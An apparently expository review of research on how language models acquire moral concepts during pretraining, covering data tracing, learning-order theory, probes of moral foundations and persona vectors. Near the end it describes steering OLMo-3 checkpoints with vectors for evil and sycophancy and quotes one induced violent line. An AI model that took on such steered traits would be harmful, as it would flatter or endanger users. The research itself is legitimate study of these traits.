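The training data for Olmo 2 is public, so researchers can search it for phrases that the model produces. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for 26,382 answers that the model's 32-billion-parameter version gave to moral questions in English. They used OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text. Of the matching documents, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training.

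Pretraining supplied the vast majority of the training text, so most phrases in the answers would match something there whatever their real origin. The matches therefore don't show that the model got its morals almost entirely from pretraining. Post-training makes up far less than 1% of the data and is overrepresented among the matches relative to its size. That could mean that it had a large influence on the answers, or just that its sample answers are written in the same style.

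The results for other languages have the same ambiguity. Farid and colleagues traced 970 answers in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, plus about 6,000 more in Chinese. Pretraining remained the largest source in every language but Russian, where the later stages supplied a much larger share of the matches. The main web collection supplied over 90% of the matching documents for English but only 18% for Russian. They suggest this could be because a mostly English model has relatively more of its useful Russian text in the later data, or because the later data contains explanations and step-by-step reasoning, which resemble moral answers in form.

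The individual matches also show that a shared phrase proves little. The most frequent sources for the Chinese answers included essay-writing services, two articles about video games and a page about the design of a restaurant. Those for the Russian answers included wikiHow's advice on studying for exams. Presumably the model learned little about right and wrong from any of these. Farid and colleagues caution that their matches are associations between wordings and do not show that any document caused a moral judgement. Showing that would require training a model without the document, or that kind of document, and checking whether its judgements changed.

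They do conclude that the model abstracts from its training text rather than copying it, because only about 3% of the tokens in its English answers belonged to matching phrases. The overlap was also the same for correct and incorrect answers, so copying doesn't seem to explain the correct ones. Their conclusion is plausible, but their search settings capped the density of matches at 5%, so the method may have been unable to detect much heavier copying. If the conclusion is right, it is consistent with a model extracting a common moral element from many domains, but it doesn't show that the model applies this element in a domain missing from its training text.

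### Authors who disagree

The most frequent sources for the English answers included a textbook chapter on ethics in management, an online debate about utilitarianism and a pastor's blog post comparing abortion with the Holocaust. Their authors would give different moral advice. A model is trained on text with conflicting values throughout pretraining, often within the same batch.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify about 474,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining mix, leaving out code and mathematics. They found that 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. At those rates, an average batch for the smaller Olmo 3 model would contain roughly 90 left-leaning documents and 50 right-leaning ones, all contributing to the same update.

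The training objective rewards a model for predicting each side as often as it appears, not for cancelling the two sides out or always predicting the majority. Suppose that 64% of writers who raise some policy support it, which is about the left's share of the political documents, and that the model has no information about who is writing. If it gives probability *s* to support, its average error is −0.64 log *s* − 0.36 log(1 − *s*), which is lowest at *s* = 0.64. A model that was certain of the majority view would have an enormous error every time an opponent wrote. If the preceding text reveals something about the writer, such as the name of a conservative magazine, the best value of *s* changes. Learning to predict such text well therefore means learning who tends to hold which values, much as Aydin and colleagues suggest with their mixture of personas.

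A model's average answers may still reflect the majority view in its training data. Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements, in many wordings, and compared the answers with the positions in their training data. Across eight policy areas the correlation was 0.88, and it was already present in most base models. This is weak evidence that a particular set of documents produced a particular opinion, because there were so few areas and the training sets contain similar positions. But it suggests that a base model can lean one way overall and still be able to write for either side.

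Training on text about family life first would not remove this conflict. Such text includes writing by parents who smack their children and by parents who regard smacking as abuse, and a model trained only on it would have to predict both. To give the model a consistent set of family values, the developers would have to select or rewrite the text as well as change its order.

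## What a network learns first when everything is shown together

Shuffling takes the order out of the training data, but a network still learns some things long before others. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of nine open language models on 91 small tasks, covering up to the first trillion tokens of each model's training. The models learned to copy words first, then to make simple changes to words and pick facts out of a passage, then logic and basic general knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. Any two models tended to learn the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (identical orders would give 1), even though their developers had used different mixes of data.

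That agreement appeared when a task counted as learned at a fixed accuracy, but not when the threshold was a share of each model's own best score. The tasks also measure skills, and separate research has examined when moral concepts emerge. Still, the training data don't come in this order, so something else must produce it, and the best-understood explanation comes from networks much simpler than language models.

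### Strong patterns before weak ones

Suppose a network receives the name of a living thing, such as a canary, and has to output its properties, such as moving and flying. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out exactly how a deep linear network learns this task. Such a network has at least two layers of weights, and each layer only multiplies and adds. It can represent only what a single layer could, but it learns differently.

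The training data amount to a table with a column for each item and a row for each property. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits the table into separate patterns, each linking a group of items with a group of properties. A pattern's singular value measures its strength. Broad patterns are usually stronger because they account for more of the table. For example, the contrast between animals and plants involves every item, whereas the contrast between birds and fish involves only the animals.

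If the weights start out small, the network learns each pattern along its own S-shaped curve:

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/*τ*) / (e^(2*st*/*τ*) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

Here *s* is the pattern's strength in the data, *a*(*t*) is how much of that strength the network has acquired by time *t*, and *a*₀ is the tiny amount it has at the start. The constant *τ* is larger when the learning rate is lower. The curve is S-shaped because *a* grows at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/*τ*. At the start, *a* grows very slowly because each layer's change is proportional to the other layer's weights, and both layers' weights are tiny. Growth then speeds up and slows again as *a* approaches *s*.

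The time the network needs to learn a pattern is approximately

(*τ*/*s*) ln(*s*/*ε*)

where *ε* is the starting strength. The logarithm changes slowly, so a pattern that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long. With only one layer the time would be *τ* ln(*s*/*ε*), which barely depends on strength, and the network would learn broad and fine patterns together. The order therefore needs both uneven patterns in the data and more than one layer.

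Learning broad patterns first leads to temporary mistakes. In one of Saxe and colleagues' examples, the network increasingly predicts that salmon can fly, although no training example describes a flying salmon, because it has learned about animals but not yet about the difference between birds and fish. The mistake disappears when the network learns that difference.

### The same order in a small transformer

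Language models are transformers, which are nonlinear and combine information from different words through a mechanism called attention. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge*, Jones and McClelland (2025) tested whether a very small transformer would follow the same order. They trained it to complete 92 sentences of the form "robin can fly", covering eight animals and plants and four relations such as "can" and "has". Every update used all 92 sentences, so no item came before another.

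At first the model learned only which endings were common after each relation, regardless of the animal or plant. For example, "grow" follows "can" far more often than "sing" does. The model then began to use the item, learning stronger patterns before weaker ones. It separated plants from animals, then trees from flowers, and finally one tree from another. The pine was the only plant without leaves, and the probability the model gave to pines having leaves rose at first, then fell as it learned the exception. The model also learned stronger patterns faster, as in the linear theory, though its learning curves did not match the theory exactly.

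This shows that the theory can hold in a transformer, but the test was easy. Each sentence had only one item to attend to, so the model hardly had to learn where to direct its attention, which is a large part of what real language models learn. Jones and McClelland think larger models probably also start by predicting from the preceding word and refine those predictions later, but they did not test this.

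Two other results support this. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives the same ordering by strength for next-token prediction, using a simplified model in which training can freely adjust the representation of each context. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks start by giving the average answer regardless of the input. The paper proves this for deep linear networks with a constant term and describes similar behaviour in larger image networks and in people.

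### A toy model with ten domains

We can apply the linear theory to moral domains with a toy model. Its data are invented, so the numbers only illustrate the theory and were not measured in any language model.

Suppose there are ten equally common domains. The correct response in domain *k* is *u* + *v*ₖ, where *u* is a value that all ten share and *v*ₖ is specific to that domain. For example, *u* could be telling people what they need to know, *v*₁ could be covering for relatives in the family domain, and *v*₂ could be driving a hard bargain in the trade domain. The shared value and the ten specific ones are vectors (lists of numbers) of magnitude 1, all at right angles to each other, so none contains any part of another. Each domain has its own input, which identifies the domain to the network.

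In mixed training, the network sees all ten domains together. The strengths of the patterns depend on the dot products between the ten targets. Each target has a dot product of 2 with itself (1 from *u* and 1 from *v*ₖ) and 1 with each of the others, because they share only *u*. The pattern in which all domains respond alike has a squared strength of 2 + 9 × 1 = 11, so its strength is √11, or about 3.3. The nine remaining patterns, which distinguish the domains, each have a squared strength of 2 − 1 = 1, so their strength is also 1.

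What the strongest pattern teaches every domain is the average of the ten targets:

*u* + 0.1(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*₁₀)

The network learns the average first. If every pattern starts at 0.001, then by time 2*τ* it has learned about 99% of the average and only 5% of the distinctions. At that point its output gives people the information they need in every domain, but with a slight tendency to cover for relatives when trading and to bargain hard at home. More training removes these tendencies, much as the earlier network stopped predicting that salmon fly, and brings each *v*ₖ to full strength in its own domain.

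In staged training, the network sees only the family at first. It learns *u* + *v*₁ as one thing, because nothing in family life separates being open with people from covering for relatives. When trade arrives, the quickest way to reduce the error is to reuse what the network already has, so its first response is a multiple of *u* + *v*₁. The multiple that best fits the new target *u* + *v*₂ is the dot product of the two targets, 1, divided by the squared length of the old one, 2. The first response to trade is therefore about

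0.5*u* + 0.5*v*₁

The habit of covering for relatives carries over exactly as strongly as the shared value.

For comparison, suppose a network has finished mixed training on all ten domains and is then given an eleventh, with the target *u* + *v*₁₁. The only pattern it can usefully reuse is the average of the ten earlier targets, whose squared length is 1 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.1. The multiple of this average that best fits the new target is 1/1.1, so the first response is about 0.91*u* plus 0.09 of each of the ten peculiarities, with the shared value ten times as strong as any one peculiarity.

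In this model, mixing the domains favours learning what they have in common, while staging them favours transferring what was learned in the first domain, including its faults. Staging is closer to how we usually picture childhood, but it isn't obviously better. A developer who wanted a model to carry honesty from one domain to the next would have reason to prefer mixing, although it doesn't meet the condition that one domain come before the others.

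### Overwriting of earlier learning

Faults carried over from the first domain don't necessarily last. If the toy network continues to train on trade alone, training adjusts the weights it learned from the family until its response to trade is exactly *u* + *v*₂. Its response to the family depends on the same weights, and with no family examples left in the data to correct it, that response becomes about 1.3(*u* + *v*₂). The network now bargains hard with relatives and no longer covers for them. It keeps the shared value because the trade examples also reinforce it.

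Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. Mixed training largely avoids it because every batch contains examples from the family that push the shared weights back. The same network could learn domains in stages without much forgetting if developers kept mixing in examples from earlier domains.

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of overwriting in two-layer linear networks in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*. The networks learned where six plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. Within a task, the same angle separated every plant's summer and winter locations, for example 120° clockwise. A second task used new plants, and its angle was either the same or different by 30° or 180°.

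When the angles differed by 30°, the networks did fairly well on the new plants from the start, but they used the new angle when they went back to the old plants. When the angles differed by 180°, they started the second task badly but used a separate part of their internal activity for it and kept the old rule intact. Except when the two tasks were identical, the networks overwrote the old lesson most when it was most useful for the new one. By analogy, learning about friends might disturb what a network had already learned about family more than learning about something unrelated would.

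People did much the same. Of the 80 participants who learned both tasks in the 30° condition, 47.5% applied the new rule when they returned to the old plants. These "lumpers" lost 6 percentage points of accuracy when the new plants first appeared, while the others, the "splitters", lost 21. The splitters remembered the summer locations of individual plants better, but were worse at applying the rule to a plant whose winter location they had never seen. So new learning can interfere with earlier learning in people as well as in networks.

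### People in blocks and networks in a mixture

An earlier experiment showed a much sharper contrast between people and networks. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) had roughly 200 adults decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Success depended on how leafy a tree was in one garden and how branchy it was in the other. Participants had to work this out from rewards and penalties alone.

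Everyone had 200 training trials per garden. Some finished one garden before starting the other, some switched every 20 or every 2 trials, and the rest saw the gardens in random order. All then took the same test, in which both gardens appeared in random order with new trees and no feedback. The people who had learned one garden at a time did best overall. They beat the random-order group by about half a standard deviation, even though that group had practised in the kind of order used in the test. They did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although they had switched only once in training.

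People's mistakes suggest why training in blocks gave higher scores. After random-order training, people more often applied one compromise rule to both gardens, based on leaves and branches together, while after training in blocks they tended to keep two separate rules. But when Flesch and colleagues made each rule depend on a combination of leaves and branches, which is hard to put into words, training in blocks no longer gave higher scores. People trained in blocks still separated the two rules better, but they also made more random errors.

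Neural networks trained on pictures of the same trees and gardens did the opposite. When the two tasks were mixed in random order, the networks quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy on both. When the tasks came in blocks, accuracy on the earlier task dropped to chance after each switch. The researchers reduced this forgetting, but did not eliminate it, by first training another network to compress and reconstruct tree images and then building on what it had learned. A language model that has already learned a detailed representation of the world may likewise forget less than a network starting from scratch when training moves to a new subject.

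The human advantage may extend beyond trees. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* describes an experiment in which people read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next. The opening location, such as the Jungle Brew House or the Deep Ocean Cafe, indicated which of two sequences the story followed, but nobody told the readers this. Training on one kind of story at a time helped them learn the sequences.

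These results support staged moral education less than they may seem to. In the garden experiment, the two tasks had unrelated rules, and success meant keeping them apart. A person who learned about trade and family life this way might remember very well which standards belong to which without transferring anything between them. Holton and colleagues' lumpers are a better example of transfer, but they were also the ones who overwrote the earlier rule. Both experiments were short, and neither gave people a reason to break a rule they had learned.

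### What the linear toy leaves out

The result for mixed training depends heavily on the ten domains being equally common. If the family domain supplied half the data and the other nine split the rest equally, the pattern that grows fastest at the start would contain *v*₁ at about 95% of the strength of *u*, so the network would begin almost as if it had trained on family data alone. Pretraining data are very uneven, so the first moral pattern a language model learns might be the habits of whichever domain or kind of writer is most common, rather than something they all share.

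The size of the starting weights also matters. The theory assumes small weights, which push the network towards reusing what it has already learned. In Holton and colleagues' simulations, networks with larger starting weights behaved more like splitters, with less transfer and less overwriting.

The toy network also receives a separate signal for each domain. Text has no such labels, and a story about a man who sells his sister a faulty car belongs to both family and trade. A language model has to infer the domain from the words, and it may carry a value into a new domain because the two domains are described in similar words. Real text also doesn't have a single correct response for each domain. If authors disagreed, the toy network could only learn their average, whereas a language model can learn which authors say what. The toy network has no temptations or competing goals, so a high *u*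 means only that it predicts the right response. A language model that did the same would know the value without necessarily holding it.

The order also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Saxe and colleagues' formula is for plain gradient descent. Language model developers have mostly used Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight, though some, including DeepSeek-V4's, have moved to a newer optimiser called Muon. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that in deep linear networks a simplified version of Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first because they have less far to go. Under this rule, the ten-domain network would finish learning the distinctions between domains when it had learned only about 30% of the average, the reverse of the toy's result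 for mixed training.

They also tested whether this affects how well a network extracts common structure. Their network had seven input domains, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output domains. The task was the same for every pair of input and output domains, but training covered only 14 of the 49 possible pairs. With plain gradient descent, the network also gave correct answers for the other 35. With simplified Muon, it memorised the 14 pairs and did poorly on the rest. Only the first network had found what the domains had in common, but the training scores didn't reveal this because both networks fitted their training examples perfectly.

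## When moral concepts and character traits appear during pretraining

The toy network with ten domains learned what the domains had in common before it learned how they differed. Researchers have examined the internals of saved checkpoints to find out whether language models learn moral concepts in a similar way. Much of this work relies on probes, so its conclusions depend on what a probe can detect.

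### How a probe works

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. OLMo-2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. To probe one layer, a researcher averages the lists for all the tokens in a sentence into a single list *h* and computes

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of 2,048 weights and *b* is a single number. The probe labels a sentence "moral" if the score is positive and "neutral" otherwise. The researcher adjusts *w* and *b* until the labels are right for a set of training sentences, then tests the probe on new ones. The language model itself does not change.

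The probe has to be tested on new sentences because a probe with 2,048 weights can nearly always separate 64 training sentences perfectly, even if their labels are random. A good score on new examples can still mislead. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a more flexible probe trained to recover the colours of objects from the activations of six models. The right colour was among its top ten predictions 82% to 88% of the time. But it scored 88% to 99% on a control task that measures how much a probe can achieve by itself.

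Even a sound probe shows only that the activations contain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that the rest of the model never uses. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* gives a possible example from a late checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B. Moral content was easiest to read in layer 10, but interfering with layer 0 affected the model's output most. This test was exploratory and lacked proper controls, and the best layer for reading varied between probes.

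A probe can also detect something other than what its designer intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories may only detect particular words. Moral probes are especially prone to this problem because a word like "betray" reveals the correct label, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the word a model has just read is very easy to identify from the earliest layers. A low score is also inconclusive because, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

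### Moral words and moral meaning

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* applied probes to 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every thousand steps from the untrained model to step 36,000, when it had read about 76 billion tokens. Each probe was tested on distinguishing the two sentences in matched pairs. The paper used four sets of pairs and counted a set as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 70%.

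| Difference between the two sentences | Example | Step when learned | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | She *betrayed* / *greeted* the woman | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| A word expressing approval or disapproval | *excellent* / *terrible* food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | She lied to her parents to *protect* / *humiliate* her brother | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
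| Correct or incorrect grammar | She handed *the finished* / *finished the* report | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The probes detected moral vocabulary first, then moral meaning, then grammar, but this order may only reflect how easily the examples in each set can be classified by their words alone. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that counts words and uses no language model. The sets that were easiest for this classifier were also the ones the probes detected first. At step 1,000, the probe for morally loaded words was 76% accurate, which was still worse than the word-counting classifier.

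The order of the last two sets is uncertain. The figure of 5,000 for context-dependent meaning comes from averaging four divisions of the sentences into training and test sets. Two of them gave 4,000 and two gave 7,000, which is later than the figure for grammar.

A separate test gives better evidence that the model represents moral meaning and not only moral words. The context-dependent pairs came in four types:

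- The motive differs, as in lying to protect or to humiliate a brother.
- The person affected differs, as when a man gives his last loaf to a hungry or a wealthy stranger.
- The consequence differs, as when keeping a secret leaves a sister safe or hurt.
- The roles differ, as when a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner.

The probe was trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shared almost none of their distinguishing words. In the finished model, its average accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for word counts. Accuracy rose from 55% at the start of training to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000, then barely changed. By step 9,000, the model had processed less than 1% of its total training text.

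Word counting is a weak baseline for this test because it treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, while a language model represents unpleasant words in similar ways. The probe might therefore have beaten it just by learning to tell pleasant words from unpleasant ones. But the published examples suggest that the model also combines an act with its circumstances to some degree. When someone gives away bread or a coat, the better act helps a hungry stranger or a shivering child, although "wealthy" is a pleasanter word than "hungry". A probe that followed pleasantness alone should have failed on this type, but accuracy was at least 80% on all four types.

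The model's data included all four types of sentence throughout its training, and only the probe was tested on a type that was new to it, so this isn't cross-domain transfer.

Probe accuracy for morally loaded words levelled off near 95% by step 4,000, so it can't show what later training did. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* therefore also measures how much random noise in the activations it takes to bring probe accuracy below 60%. Correcting for the size of the activations, which also changes during training, removed most of the large changes this measure had shown long after accuracy levelled off.

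In a small experiment on moral lessons, the noise test was more informative than probe accuracy. Three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint received extra training, one on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, one on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three, so by this measure moral stories improved the model's grasp of moral words no more than Darwin did. In the copy trained on moral statements, it took about a quarter less noise to destroy the distinction, even after the correction for size, though the difference from the copy trained on stories was barely statistically significant. At most, this hints that training on a repeated rule produces a more fragile distinction than training on ordinary prose, with or without a moral.

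### What the six foundations share

In a follow-up, Reblitz-Richardson compared the probes for the six moral foundations with one another. The weights *w* of each probe define a direction in the model's activation space, along which sentences about that foundation differ from neutral ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(*w*₁, *w*₂) = (*w*₁·*w*₂) / (|*w*₁| |*w*₂|)

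The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For two random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions, it is almost always close to 0. Six foundations make 15 pairs, and the mean cosine similarity is the average over these pairs.

A simple model helps to interpret this average. Suppose that each foundation's direction combines a part *s* that all six share with a part *u*ᵢ of its own, and that all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another:

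*d*ᵢ = √*c* *s* + √(1 − *c*) *u*ᵢ

The cosine between any two of these directions is then exactly *c*. With a mean cosine of 0.26, the shared part would account for 26% of each direction's squared length, and the part specific to that foundation would account for the other 74%.

The same 37 checkpoints show how the mean cosine developed.

| Training step | Mean cosine | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
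| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The six directions became more alike until about step 5,000, then slowly moved apart while accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that the model learned something common to all six early and kept refining the differences. This order resembles the one in the linear theory.

But the resemblance is loose. When the toy network had learned little beyond the average of its ten domains, it responded to them almost identically, which would correspond to a cosine close to 1. The foundations' average cosine never exceeded 0.34, so their directions were mostly distinct at every checkpoint. Measurement error probably also explains part of the early rise. A probe barely better than chance has a partly random direction, and random directions have cosines near 0, so the average would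 rise as the probes improved even if the underlying structure stayed the same. Measurement error doesn't explain the later fall, because the probes had stopped improving by then, but that fall is only 0.05.

Another possibility is that the model first learned one foundation, perhaps care, and then extended it to the others, which would be closer to transfer. Cosine similarity can't rule this out, because it is symmetric and doesn't show which foundation came first. But if care had spread to the others, a probe for care should have become accurate before the rest, and the other directions should have started out close to the care direction. Instead, all six probes went from poor to nearly perfect within the first 3,000 steps.

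At step 1,000, the best layer classified all 16 test sentences correctly for authority, 14 for care and 10 for loyalty. With so few sentences and a single run, Reblitz-Richardson's data can't establish the order in which the model learned the foundations. The model could also have learned them one after another between two checkpoints, which are about 2 billion tokens apart. The evidence favours joint learning over spreading from one foundation to the others, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned one slightly earlier.

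### Is the shared part moral?

Reblitz-Richardson built six comparison probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammar, tense, number and topic, to test whether any six probes that separate striking sentences from bland ones would be similar. In the finished model, the comparison probes were just as accurate as the moral-foundation probes, but their mean cosine was 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral foundations.

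The result also depended on the choice of neutral sentences. Both sets of probes paired each striking sentence with its own matched neutral sentence. When the non-moral probes instead shared one pool of 40 neutral statements, their mean cosine rose to 0.53, higher than that of the moral probes. So this kind of similarity is easy to produce by accident, and the matched sentences seem to have prevented it.

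The comparison still somewhat favors the moral interpretation, because care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern, whereas tense and topic have no obvious reason to resemble each other. Six emotions or six crimes might also have a mean cosine of 0.26. The similarity could also come from emotional tone, since betrayal, cruelty and cheating are all upsetting. The shared part could then represent "something bad is happening" rather than anything particularly moral. Sentiment was only one of the six comparison concepts, so the experiment couldn't show whether several emotionally charged concepts would share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this gap.

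The directions are also imprecise, because each probe has 2,049 adjustable parameters but only 32 pairs of sentences to train on. Retraining the probes on random resamples of those pairs gave reasonably stable directions only from layer 6 upwards, so the averages in the table leave out the earlier layers.

A replication on the larger OLMo-2 7B raises a further doubt. It used 30 short scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which psychologists had written and tested on people. The six directions again had positive cosines with one another. But the care direction from the vignettes had a cosine of only 0.19 with the care direction from the original sentences, and the two authority directions had a cosine of 0.07. By the same method, directions for different foundations within the original sentences had a mean cosine of about 0.41. A foundation's direction thus seems to depend more on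 who wrote the sentences than on which foundation they illustrate, though some of this is noise because there were only five vignettes per foundation.

### Moral foundations in finished base models

Yu and colleagues looked for five of these foundations, all but liberty, in seven base models and the seven corresponding assistants. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. To find each foundation's direction without training a probe, the researchers wrote about 200 short scenarios per foundation with the help of a language model, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about a foundation, such as loyalty, scored higher along that foundation's direction than posts that were only about social norms.

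The distinctions appeared in all 35 combinations of base model and moral foundation. They very likely exist before post-training, in models from several companies. The study included no intermediate checkpoints, so it doesn't show when they appeared, and midtraining could have contributed.

The separation was weak, however. In the typical base model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random comparison post about 61% of the time, and a random post about loyalty did so 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. These figures come from the layer of each model that separated the posts best. Reddit posts are messier than matched sentence pairs, and the near-perfect probe scores on the pairs probably make the foundations look more clear-cut than they are in ordinary text.

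Post-training affected these distinctions differently in each model. It made care much easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity easier in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B it made all five foundations harder to separate, and in Llama-3.1-70B it changed little. It also made the Llama models more consistent. Before post-training, the direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, so that moral posts scored below the comparison posts. Post-training reduced this to 4%.

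When Yu and colleagues pushed models along these directions to shift their moral judgements, a stronger push produced a proportionally larger change in answers to a moral questionnaire in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to such pushes but made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral more responsive. A developer can thus strengthen or weaken the influence of a moral concept that a model learned in pretraining.

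### Do foundations cluster as psychologists expect?

Moral foundations theory predicts that the foundations fall into two groups. Care and fairness, usually with liberty, protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. If models had learned this structure from human writing, foundations in the same group should be closer to each other than to those in the other group.

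Neither study found this. The cosines that Reblitz-Richardson reports for layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B average about 0.265 within the two groups and 0.26 between them. A formal test also found nothing. The predicted division never ranked higher than fourth among the ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. Even ranking first would not have been statistically significant, because it would happen by chance one time in ten.

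Yu and colleagues measured how well Reddit posts about one moral foundation separated from posts about another in 14 models. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14, which fits the theory. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was clearly separate from every other foundation in 12. These two results don't fit the theory, and they are in tension with the paper's broader claim that the models' moral geometry matches human judgement.

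The two studies' results differ on sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson found it grouped with care in 10 of 16 layers and suggests that both are about protecting something vulnerable. Yu and colleagues found it far from care in most of their models. The methods differ enough to explain this, since one study compared probe directions and the other compared scores on Reddit posts. The results agree more closely at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, where loyalty and authority were the closest pair and fairness was slightly closer to authority than to care.

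Failing to find the two groups doesn't mean that models organise morality in an inhuman way, because Yu and colleagues cite cross-cultural research in which people's answers don't consistently form these groups either. Foundations may also be a poor guide to how a model sorts moral text. When Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to cluster moral sentences by their activations in OLMo-2 7B, the clusters had almost no relation to the foundations (0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). The clusters might have followed topic or setting, which would be more relevant to domains, but the sentences had labels only for foundations.

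### Character traits

A model can recognise concepts like care and fairness in a text. Character traits are closer to conduct, because a researcher can check whether the model's own writing shows them. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the traits of evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B.

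A base model can't follow an instruction to be evil, so researchers had it continue stories about a man named Alex. The stories described Alex as either intent on causing harm or kind, then introduced a situation such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". A second model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept the continuations that scored above 50 out of 100 on both, and subtracted the average activations for the kind Alex from those for the evil one. This gave them a direction for evil, which they call a persona vector.

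They then tested whether adding this direction to the model's activations made its writing more evil. They gave the model new situations without any description of Alex and added the vector at each token, scaled for most traits to half the usual size of the activations. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, and the same was true of vectors built from the same continuations with the labels "evil" and "kind" shuffled. The real vectors had effects three to ten times larger.

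The first working vectors came from the checkpoint at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. At the speeds given for Olmo 3, that is less than an hour of training. At 21 billion tokens, the model continued a sentence about Alex and his business competitors with a claim that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". The two checkpoints before 13 billion tokens produced text that was incoherent or didn't show the trait. The directions may already have existed at those checkpoints, because this method can't find them until the model can write.

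The traits didn't all appear at once. The vector for evil was close to full strength almost as soon as it could be measured, while the one for humour had only a weak effect even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because evil is common online and simple to portray, whereas humour requires skills that the model was still acquiring. This is plausible, but they also applied the humour vector at a lower strength (0.3 of the usual activation size instead of 0.5) to keep the text coherent, which would reduce its effect. When they repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, humour was easier to induce, so the order of the traits may not hold for models in general.

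The directions also changed after they first appeared, and the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of pretraining. The vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel, which could mean the traits share a component, as the moral foundations seem to. Among the kinds of evil in the stories, harm as a means to an end was common throughout, but cruelty for pleasure became more frequent early in training.

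### Persistence after post-training

Despite these changes, adding an early checkpoint's vector for evil or sycophancy still made the finished assistant's answers more evil or sycophantic, though vectors from later checkpoints had more effect. Post-training had evidently not replaced the trait's representation with a new one. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training selects a character from those the model learned to portray in pretraining.

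Post-training changed how strongly the vectors acted. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impoliteness vector, presumably because the sample answers used in training are polite. Preference optimisation made evil and sycophancy harder to induce, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. In the assistant version of Apertus-8B, evil vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect, so early directions don't always keep working after post-training. The earliest available Apertus checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of its training, so we can't tell whether traits appear as early there as in OLMo-3.

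Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that developers should intervene during pretraining, especially near the beginning, when these traits take shape. Their evidence is indirect. They show that the directions form early and usually persist, but they didn't test whether changing the early data would change the finished assistant's behavior. If later text would produce the same directions, filtering the first 1% of the data would achieve little.

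### From concepts to values and domains

There is strong evidence from several model families, and from methods with different weaknesses, that models acquire moral concepts early in pretraining. In some cases, the internal directions for these concepts affect what the model writes. The evidence that a base model holds any values is much weaker. Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed a model that could write both a cruel Alex and a kind one to find the direction for evil, so finding it doesn't show which of them the model favours.

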